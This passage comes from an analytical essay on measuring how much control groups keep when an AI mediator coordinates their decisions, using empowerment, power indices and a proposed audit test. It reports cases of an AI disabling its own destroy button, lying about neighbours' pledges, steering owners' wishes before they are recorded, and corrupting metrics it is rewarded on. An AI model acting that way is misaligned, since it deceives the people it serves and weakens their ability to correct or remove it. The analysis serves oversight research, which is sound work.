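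| Mediator enacts the choice of a resident drawn by lot | 1/2 for each project | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mediator always builds A | 1 for A, 0 for the others | 0 | 0 |

The lottery scores higher than having no mediator on both measures. Individual power rises from −6, the logarithm of 4 × (1/16)², to 0, the logarithm of 4 × (1/2)². But the mediator that ignores everybody also has an individual power of 0, because 1² + 0 + 0 + 0 is 1 as well. Of the two measures, only capacity distinguishes it from the fair lottery.

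The two tie only when the exponent is 2, because in this example the lottery scores 2 minus the exponent and the dictator always scores 0. A lower exponent favours the lottery, and a higher one favours the dictator. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2 for reasons of symmetry. With k possible goals, a person who can bring about any of them for certain has log2 k bits. If chance decides everything and each goal has probability 1/k, an exponent of 2 gives her minus log2 k. She scores 0, halfway between, in a world where the same thing happens whatever she does, which they interpret as a world where neither the person nor "nature" has any power.

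That interpretation is reasonable for a law of physics but not for a mediator. If project A goes ahead every time because somebody configured the software to build it, the formula leaves out somebody with a great deal of power.

The −6 also depends on the assumption that nobody could want the contractor to build nothing. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require the list of goals to cover every possible state of the world, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement. If "no project" counts as a goal, Ann attains it with probability 15/16 by voting for any project, and her power without a mediator rises to about −0.16. If she can also abstain, she can prevent every project for certain, and her power becomes about 0.02. Her power is then slightly higher without a mediator than with either one, provided that neither mediator lets an abstention stop the work. Requiring everyone's agreement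 gives each resident a veto. Whether a mediator that removes this veto increases a resident's power depends on whether the list of goals includes "no project".

### A lottery with crossed wires

Capacity does better than individual power on the dictator, but it fails on a different mediator. Suppose an error makes the lottery software draw a resident and then build the project listed after the one she chose, with A following D. Ann's vote influences the result as strongly as before, so her capacity is still 0.21 bits. But she now gets the project she wants only when the software draws a neighbour who voted for the one before it, which has probability 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/6. Her individual power falls from 0 to about −3.2.

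If Ann found out about the error, she could regain her one-half chance by voting for the project before the one she wanted. Her low score therefore depends on assuming that she does not know how the software works. That is usually a fair assumption for users of a real mediator.

A group could calculate both measures and reject a mediator if either gave a bad result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a more practical check that needs only two statistics from a system's records: how often people got what they were pursuing, and how often the outcomes would have satisfied a goal picked at random from the list. The further apart the two rates are, the more information the outcomes must carry about people's goals.

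| Arrangement | How often Ann gets what she wants | How often chance would satisfy a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mediator | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Lottery | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always A | 1/4, averaged over the four projects | 1/4 |
| Lottery with the error | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The comparison separates all the cases. The dictator does exactly as well as chance, the faulty lottery does worse, and the working lottery does twice as well as chance. Having no mediator gives the largest ratio, four to one, but the rates are so low that Ann hardly ever gets anything. A group would have to look at both the ratio and the rates.

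The check is only as reliable as the record of what people wanted, which the mediator would often compile itself. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the statistics to monitor a system and not to train it, because rewarding a system for its own measurements corrupts them. A mediator that talked residents into wanting project A before recording their wishes would also get an excellent score, because every measure here takes the goals as given.

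### When the neighbours are noise

Ann's capacity treats her neighbours' votes as random interference. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, modelling each agent's actions as signals to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. In the simulations, each agent tried to maximise its own empowerment. A flock of 125 agents split into two groups heading in opposite directions, whereas such flocks usually settle on a shared direction. When two agents were physically joined, they cooperated if they were about equally strong, and otherwise one dominated the other.

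Simulated flocks show that a system designed to increase each person's separate influence won't necessarily help people agree, and may help one person while harming another, though flocks are very different from residents' meetings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Claire Yang and others in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the simulated environments. A resident's personal delegate could easily reduce her neighbours' empowerment in the same way.

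Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by combining everyone's individual power into an aggregate that gives extra weight to the people who have least. The combination is

aggregate power = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−x × individual power)

where a larger x protects the weakest more strongly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, set x at 1. At that value, taking away one person's last bit of power cannot be made up for by giving any amount to one other person who already has at least a bit.

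The aggregate does penalise a mediator that serves only one resident. If the mediator always enacts Ann's choice, she has 2 bits of individual power. Each of her neighbours gets any given project with probability 1/4, whatever that neighbour does, and so has −2 bits. The aggregate is then about −3.0, compared with −1.6 for the lottery. But the mediator that always builds A also scores −1.6. An AI system that followed this measure would therefore ignore all three residents rather than obey one of them, because a fixed result is at least reliable.

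### Treating the residents as one actor

Control can also be calculated for the residents as a group instead of one at a time, which may better suit a question about collective control. Salge and colleagues note that several actuators, even independent ones, can always be written as a single actuator. The three residents then become one actor with 64 possible combinations of votes.

Without a mediator, this actor can produce five results: any of the four projects, by voting for it unanimously, or nothing, by disagreeing. Its capacity is log2 5, or about 2.32 bits, the maximum for any arrangement with five results. The thirty dissatisfied owners in the block of flats would also get the maximum score, because together they could already do everything the law allowed.

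The calculation shows no benefit from mediation because it assumes that the residents coordinate perfectly and without effort, which is what they need a mediator for. The lottery even reduces their joint capacity to 2 bits, because they can no longer arrange for the contractor to build nothing.

| Arrangement | Joint capacity of the three residents, in bits | Aggregate power with x = 1, in bits |
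| --- | --- | --- |
| No mediator | 2.32 | −7.6 |
| Lottery | 2 | −1.6 |
| Always Ann's choice | 2 | −3.0 |
| Always A | 0 | −1.6 |

Joint capacity reveals the dictator, but it gives the same score to a mediator that treats the residents equally and one that works only for Ann. The formula combines the three people into one actor, so it has no term for which of them decides.

In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv distinguish between the total capacity of several agents, which requires them to choose independently, and their joint capacity, which lets them coordinate. Joint capacity is never smaller than total capacity, and the difference is what coordination could add. The three residents have a total capacity of about 1.09 bits, so perfect coordination would slightly more than double it. Capdepuy and colleagues studied pairs of agents and, in a large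 numerical search, never found that coordination more than doubled total capacity.

Even the lower figure, 1.09 bits, is too high for residents who have never spoken. To reach it, all three must favour the same project, voting for it about 71% of the time, and share the same second choice. They vote independently, but somebody must have told them which project to favour. If all three vote at random, their votes transmit only 0.46 bits.

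### A mediator that could change its mind

All these scores assume that the mediator's behaviour is fixed. The lottery's score of 0.21 bits depends on the mediator continuing to draw lots. If the mediator is free to build any project, Ann's guaranteed value is zero for every project, even if the mediator has always run the lottery faithfully, because it could still build something else. The same is true for the three residents together, although without a mediator they could have secured any project by agreeing on it. If the mediator cannot depart from the lottery, for instance because the residents draw the lots themselves in public, Ann keeps her one-half chance as long as her neighbours keep voting at random.

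Heitzig and Potham bring some of this caution into their 2025 version. In their model, people plan as if the AI system will take the worst action it has not ruled out. The system therefore gains by making binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it cannot do. But the power score is still calculated from the system's expected behavior, so a well-behaved mediator with complete discretion can score highly.

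Their 2026 paper suggests hedging by assuming that the system may at some point stop working or start trying to minimise people's power, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it. This hedge is much milder than assuming the worst case. If there were a 10% chance that the lottery mediator would deny Ann whatever she wanted, her chance of getting it would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, and her individual power only from 0 to about −0.3.

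A system that pursued this measure might also be hard to remove. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI system that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most of the settings they consider, it disables the destroy button, because people who destroyed it would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are likely to press it often or would lose a lot of power while the system was paused. A more useful mediator would therefore have a stronger reason to stop the group from getting rid of it. Heitzig and Potham list disabling the buttons among the effects that may be undesirable, but they say it is unclear whether it is undesirable, since the system does it only when that increases human power as they measure it.

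### People who make mistakes

Empowerment assumes that a person can use every option she has. Heitzig and Potham object that real people choose badly from long lists, and their measure can take this into account because it includes a model of human behaviour. In one of their examples, a person picks the option she wants with probability

e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

where k is the number of options and b is how reliably she chooses. With an exponent of 2, her power is greatest when there are about e^b − 1 options. If b is 3, for example, the best number is about 19. She then gets what she wants slightly more than half the time and has about 2.4 bits of individual power. With 100 options she gets it only 17% of the time and has about 1.5 bits. Her capacity, which ignores her mistakes, would rise from about 4.2 bits to 6.6.

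A mediator that shows residents a shortlist could therefore increase their power, even though choosing the shortlist is a form of agenda control. The formula counts every goal on the shortlist equally and treats goals left off it as simply other goals. It does not measure whether the project most residents want is among the 19.

The same reasoning supports asking people to confirm important decisions. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and slightly prefers to get things done sooner. If the system acts on her first order, the probability that she gets what she wants, discounted for delay, is 0.89. If it asks her once to confirm, and starts again when the two answers differ, the discounted probability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the added delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. The calculation assumes that she thinks as carefully about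 the second answer as the first. People who approve requests out of habit may not do so.

Bounded rationality could also repair the flaw in joint capacity, by replacing the assumption of perfect coordination with a realistic model of how groups behave. Suppose the three residents have agreed on a project, but each independently gets her vote wrong one time in five. They all vote as agreed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. Applying the formula for individual power to the whole group gives about 0.07 bits. A mediator that eliminated the mistakes by reminding everyone what they had agreed would raise this to 2 bits, and would be credited with nearly all of the group's power. If the residents made mistakes only one time in a hundred, they would already have about 1.9 bits without the mediator, and it would get hardly any credit for the same reminders. Because the credit depends so heavily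 on the error rate, whoever estimated that rate would largely determine how useful the mediator appeared.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms make aggregate power depend only on the power of individuals, and they have not developed a measure for groups. In a footnote, they mention that one could instead define the collective power of every possible group from its joint goals and its ability to attain them, then base the aggregate on those values. They do not say what a group's goal would be when its members disagree. They also leave for later research how far people can affect each other's power, which is most of the problem for residents who need each other's votes.

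Heitzig and Potham warn that a system maximising their measure might, as a side effect, give people incorrect beliefs about each other, because in some dilemmas people do better if they believe others will cooperate, even when that belief is false. For example, a mediator collecting pledges for a roof repair could falsely tell each resident that nearly everyone else had signed. If they all believed it and signed, the repair would go ahead, and each resident's individual power would rise because of the lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts.

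## How to credit collective action that a mediator made possible

When a mediator helps three residents get a roof repaired, any measure of the residents' influence needs a rule for how much of the repair to credit to them. Depending on the rule, they can get all of the credit or none.

### The mediator as a tool

The simplest rule is to treat the mediator as a tool and give the residents all the credit. Chin and colleagues provide a reasonable basis for this by distinguishing an entity, which sets goals, from a system, which the entity uses to reach them. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C is the entity, and the heating is her system. If the residents choose to repair the roof and the mediator only collects signatures, the mediator is their system and the repair is their achievement.

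The rule fails when the tool also chooses the goal. Chin and colleagues warn that companies that adopt AI-drafted strategies can lose the ability to set their own goals. They also describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took its slogan as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. The slogan allegedly came from an AI tool that staff had asked for a rhyming phrase. Seven people reportedly took part in the approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

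The tool rule would attribute the slogan entirely to the marketing team. That assigns blame sensibly but describes control poorly if nobody on the team wanted to cause offence. A telephone doesn't raise this difficulty, because it carries a call about the lift just as well as a call about the roof.

### Taking the mediator away

Under the opposite rule, credit depends on what the same group would have achieved without the mediator. If the residents would have achieved nothing, the mediator gets all the credit. By the same reasoning, the telephone company would deserve the credit for everything people arrange by telephone, and an owner who lives abroad and votes by telephone would have no influence of her own.

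Crediting each participant with what would be lost without them also gives the wrong amounts. If a project needs three residents and a mediator, removing any one of the four stops it, so each gets all the credit and the total comes to 400%. If either of two mediators would do, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, even though the residents needed one of them.

The comparison is still a good measure of what the mediator added, as long as the alternative is realistic. Without a telephone, the owner abroad would write letters. Suppose the residents complete 10% of their worthwhile projects by letter and 80% with a mediator. The mediator then raises the completion rate by 70 percentage points, but this figure doesn't show who chose the projects.

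Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to divide the credit between a person and a machine. They consider how uncertain the result remains to an observer who already knows what the machine perceived, concluded and recommended:

human share = uncertainty about the result given the machine's part ÷ total uncertainty about the result

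Suppose a mediator recommends repairing the roof half the time and waiting half the time, and the owners follow its advice in 97% of cases, whichever it recommends. The total uncertainty about their decision is 1 bit, and 0.19 bits remain once the observer knows the recommendation. The owners' share is therefore 19%, although they make the final decision every time. Douer and Meyer applied the formula to weapons that need a human operator, and concluded that policies that keep a human in the loop can be misleading because the human share is often low.

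The formula works badly for a mediator that bases its recommendations on people's preferences. Suppose it collects the owners' preferences and recommends exactly what they want, and they always approve. Knowing the recommendation then leaves no uncertainty about their decision, so the owners' share is zero. Their share would also be zero if the mediator tossed a coin and they approved whatever came up. This problem doesn't arise in the weapons example because the human and the machine observe the target separately.

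### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) examine who has the power to decide, rather than dividing up the credit for each project. Their model, developed at the research organisation RAND, uses decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants whose agreement is enough to fix the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. If a plan needs the votes of 21 out of 40 flat owners, every set of 21 owners is a minimal decisive coalition, and there are about 131 billion of them.

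The model measures how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Moon and Boudreaux also identify three ways AI can erode human agency. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the deciding group, or AI systems may control the agenda. The table applies these to the block of flats.

| Arrangement | Number of minimal coalitions | Members of each |
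| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 21 of the forty owners can pass a plan | 131 billion | 21 owners |
| Automation leaves only five owners with a vote, and three must agree | 10 | 3 owners |
| The mediator must also approve the plan | 131 billion | 21 owners and the mediator |
| The mediator has no vote but writes the only plan | 131 billion | 21 owners |

Counting votes detects the first two changes but not the mediator that writes the plan, since the last row is identical to the first. This gap is serious because a participant without a vote can have great power. The slides for *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which models agenda control, list "Dictatorial Power" as the result for a chair who doesn't vote.

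The model can detect such a mediator if decisiveness covers every project the owners might want, not just the plan in front of them. Suppose the draft leaves out the lift and the owners can't propose anything themselves. Then 21 owners can't get the lift on their own, and every coalition that can get it includes the mediator. If any owner may propose a rival plan, 21 owners are enough again. The measure therefore depends on who may propose plans, which the building's rules should make clear.

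Projects that never reached anyone are harder to list. Boudreaux told RAND that an AI system's control over which options people see would be "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know what it had excluded. Moon and Boudreaux recommend developing benchmarks for whether AI systems shape the alternatives people see. They also suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. But a mediator that wrote the only plan would easily meet that requirement.

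The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from this point, after which people might be unable to recover their influence. The danger depends on who the coalition's members are and whether anyone outside it can change the rules. For example, three residents who decide everything unanimously also form a single minimal coalition, but they are no cause for concern.

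### Working the Shapley-Shubik index

Coalitions can also be used to divide credit into shares that always add up to 100%. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* describes the Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, as the standard measure of voting power in the theory of cooperative games. The calculation covers every order in which the participants could join a project one at a time. In each order, the credit goes to the participant whose arrival makes the group able to succeed. A participant's index is the share of orders in which that participant gets the credit.

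If a project needs three residents and one mediator, it can't go ahead until all four have joined. The last to join gets the credit, and each is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each has an index of 1/4.

Now suppose there are two mediators and either one is enough. The five participants can arrive in 120 orders. A mediator gets the credit only if all three residents arrive before it and the other mediator arrives after it. The residents can arrive in six orders, so this happens in 6 of the 120 orders, and each mediator has an index of 1/20. The residents share the remaining 9/10, or 3/10 each.

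More competition reduces the mediators' share quickly.

| Independent mediators, any of which will do | All mediators together | Each mediator | Each resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.7% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 0.035% | 33.2% |

These figures assume that the mediators are independent. If two of them run on the same model, its developer could shut both down at once, so they may count as one participant, whose share is again 1/4. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adapts a related index to participants that are linked in advance, and uses it to study power in the International Monetary Fund. Whether to count two mediators as one depends on the question. A shared model links them in a study of outages or common bias, but they may count separately in a study of pricing, since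 rival operators may set different prices.

The choice of index also affects the mediators' share of power. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) contrasts the Shapley-Shubik index with the Banzhaf index, which ignores the order of arrival and counts the coalitions in which a participant is essential. With three residents and two interchangeable mediators, three coalitions can succeed: all the residents with the first mediator, with the second, or with both. Each resident is essential in all three and each mediator in one, so each resident has 3/11 of the power and each mediator has 1/11. Together the mediators have 18% of the power on the Banzhaf index, compared with 10% on the Shapley-Shubik index.

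More strangely, the Shapley-Shubik index gives the mediator 49% of the credit, and each owner about 1.3%, if a plan needs 21 of the forty owners and the only available mediator. Participants are assumed to join in random order, and the credit goes to the one whose arrival makes the plan possible. The mediator is equally likely to join at any of 41 places, and in 20 of them at least 21 owners have already joined. A second independent mediator would halve the mediators' combined share to 24%. But if the owners could reach each other only by telephone, the telephone network would also get 49%, although it doesn't influence what they discuss.

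### Being necessary is not choosing the direction

The telephone network scores so well because the index measures how much the others need each participant. The index helps predict who could demand a high price or stop the project. It doesn't measure who chooses between the lift and the roof, so a mediator that collects signatures for a project the residents chose gets the same 1/4 as a mediator that chooses the project for them.

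*Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power, defines a coalition as having "Full Control" over a statement if it can make the statement true and can also make it false. When a roof repair needs three residents and a mediator, each of them has only one-sided power, because any one can stop the repair but none can bring it about alone. All four together have full control because they can do either.

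Now suppose the residents sign up for "a repair" and the mediator decides whether that means the lift or the roof. Once they have signed, the mediator alone has full control over which one they get. According to *Beyond Ability*, whenever one coalition has full control over a statement, the people outside it can't settle it either way. The residents would still get three quarters of the credit on the Shapley-Shubik index.

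Economists have extended the indices to choices between several options. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, change one voter's ranking of the options at random and check whether the committee's decision changes. They divide how often it changes by how often it would change if that voter were a dictator. The result runs from 0 for a voter who never affects the decision to 1 for a dictator.

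This is much closer to the definition of collective control, but a mediator has no ballot to change. Kurz and colleagues give an example of how it could still have power. A hiring committee has blocs of six, five and three members, each with its own ranking of five candidates. If everyone votes sincerely, one candidate wins under plurality voting, another after a runoff, a third in pairwise contests and a fourth when members award points by rank. The fifth could win under approval voting. Whoever chooses the voting rule can therefore choose the winner without having a vote or changing anyone's mind.

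### Changing the wants, then changing the mediator

An auditor could test whether the group or the mediator is choosing the direction of collective action. She first varies what the members want while keeping the mediator the same, and records how far the outcome moves. She then varies the mediator while keeping the members' wants the same, and records the same thing. If the outcome depends strongly on the wants and hardly at all on the mediator, the group is choosing the direction. If the reverse is true, the mediator or its operator is choosing it.

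Suppose the auditor tests two mediators on two versions of the block of flats. In one version most owners want the lift, and in the other most want the roof.

| How the two mediators behave | Outcome changes when the wants change | Outcome changes when the mediator changes | Outcome matches the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both follow the majority | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| One always picks the lift, the other always the roof | 0% | 100% | 50% |
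| One follows the majority, the other does the opposite | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Both always pick the lift | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The last column is necessary because an outcome can respond to people's wants in the wrong direction. In the bottom row, both mediators have the same bias, so swapping them changes nothing, and the auditor might conclude that the choice of mediator doesn't matter. She should therefore also compare them with something unlikely to share the bias, such as a human secretary. She should also check that there was more than one option, since both figures would be zero if the law required the owners to mend the lift.

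No published study appears to propose the whole test, but researchers have developed most of its parts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' goal revelation varies a person's goal while holding the AI system's policy fixed. In *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) define a person's menu as the outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. They note that when all voters agree, each is satisfied but none could change the result alone. An auditor who changed only one owner's wants at a time could therefore find no influence even when the group fully controls the decision, so she also has to change many owners' wants together.

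*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) comes closest to the full test. Its experiment gave three AI models the same 2,000 sets of ratings, each with two users' scores for five options. In most sets, the option with the highest total score was not the one that left the less satisfied user happiest. In one case, the users gave option C scores of 1 and 9 and option D scores of 4 and 4. When the users let the model decide how to combine their preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

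Such differences were common. Among 600 conflicts based on real film ratings, Qwen chose the option with the highest total 86.0% of the time and Claude 40.5%. Swapping one for the other must therefore have changed the result in at least 45% of these cases. Choices also varied within each model. When Du repeated an identical request on some of the invented ratings, the choice changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. An auditor needs to measure this random variation, or she may mistake it for the influence of a mediator.

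When Du told the models which rule to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, so changing the model made no difference. When nobody specified a rule, the models made a choice themselves in at least 93% of conflicts. When users told the models to leave the trade-off to them, the models almost always listed the alternatives and asked which to take. A group can evidently keep this choice for itself by asking to, at least with two people and numerical ratings. Du did not measure how much outcomes changed when people's wants changed, which the first half of the test requires.

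*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities, with a combined budget of $7,200. AI facilitators joined some discussions but had no vote. In the larger experiment, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with one type of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with another. Agreement within groups did not change significantly.

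Parisi and colleagues assigned the conditions at random, so the groups should have wanted similar things on average. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, and that this made the proposals seem more legitimate or gave the group a figure to start from. But the researchers had not designed the study around shifts for individual charities, and with nine charities some differences could arise by chance. In its office market, Anthropic also assigned models to people at random, which allowed a similar comparison of prices.

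### What the test needs

To run the test, an auditor needs a record of what members wanted, permission to rerun the mediator with altered opinions, at least one alternative, and several runs of every combination. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a similar design to examine whether AI models' apparent preferences depend on how researchers measure them. It separates differences between models from differences that appear only with a particular method, and from random variation. It found no stable difference between models on four of 15 outcomes, but fairly consistent differences on human oversight. A mediator could likewise follow the owners closely on cleaning and hardly at all on large contracts, so an average over all decisions might mislead them.

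The comparison also depends on how much the auditor varies each side. If she tests ten nearly identical sets of wants and two very different mediators, the mediators will seem to matter more. She could get the opposite result by inventing extreme wants and testing two versions of the same model. A fair test would use wants that owners have expressed and mediators they could realistically hire, and the auditor should choose both before seeing any results.

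Rerunning a mediator is easy if it drafts one statement from written opinions, but much harder if it negotiates over several weeks, because each side would have responded differently to a different draft. *Mostly Sunny* (2014), a survey of research on power indices, observes that procedures with several stages and strategic participants need more than a simple index. It points to a framework by Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén that measures how sensitive the outcome is once everyone has adjusted. Applying this to a mediator would mean simulating each side's replies, so the result would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

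### When the mediator has shaped the wants

Like the existing measures, the test takes people's wants as given, even if the mediator has shaped them. Suppose 24 of the 40 owners want the lift and 16 want the roof, and the mediator persuades five of the lift's supporters to switch before anyone records their wishes. A majority of 21 now wants the roof and gets it. If the mediator follows the majority in every rerun, it will pass the test perfectly.

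Oberman describes a person whose wants have shifted as having her "hands free and aim moved", and leaves the problem for future work. Asking the people affected may not help, because they can experience such a change as their own, as Chin and colleagues point out.

A partial solution is to record what people want before the mediator speaks to any of them, and to count everything that follows as part of the mediator's effect. If one mediator leaves the owners with a lift and another talks them into a roof, the auditor will then see the difference when she swaps the mediators. With real owners, she would have to assign similar groups to different mediators, because people would remember their first conversation.

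One drawback of this approach is that it also counts good advice as influence. The five owners may have changed their minds because the mediator told them, correctly, that the roof was about to leak. The auditor would have to read the conversations to judge whether the mediator informed people or manipulated them, because no formula can distinguish the two. Recording the owners' wishes in advance also comes too late if they have used the same mediator for ten years.

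### What to report side by side

A single score for a mediator would have to combine how much it helps a group achieve with how closely it follows the group's wishes. Suppose one mediator completes 90% of projects, but the outcome changes only 30% of the time when the majority's preference changes. Another completes 50%, and its outcomes change 80% of the time. If both figures count equally, the second mediator scores higher, 65 to 60. If completion counts twice as much, the first scores higher, 70 to 60. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which mediator ranks higher, so a group is better off seeing the two figures separately.

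| What to report | How to obtain it |
| --- | --- |
| Projects completed with the mediator and with the best realistic alternative | Past records or a trial period |
| How often the outcome changes when the wants change | First half of the two-way test |
| How often it changes when the mediator changes | Second half of the test, compared with identical reruns |
| How often it matches what people wanted beforehand | Wishes recorded before the mediator speaks to anyone |
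| Who has to agree, who can propose, and how many independent mediators are available | The group's rules and the mediators' suppliers |
| What the group could still secure if the mediator stopped or turned against it | A trial without the mediator, and a review of its powers |
| How satisfied and included members feel | A survey |

The survey results should be reported separately because people can like a process that steers them. Parisi and colleagues found that participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the facilitators did not make participation more equal. The researchers recommend separately assessing outcomes, how decisions shift, the discussion and people's perceptions.

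Some proposed indicators for whole societies would be hard to interpret without such a breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. That fraction could rise because companies use AI to carry out what their shareholders want, or because nobody is directing the systems. They also suggest measuring how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, which is closer to the first half of the two-way test. Researchers would need to repeat both measurements over the years, because an operator can update a mediator overnight and a group's ability to manage without it may fade slowly.
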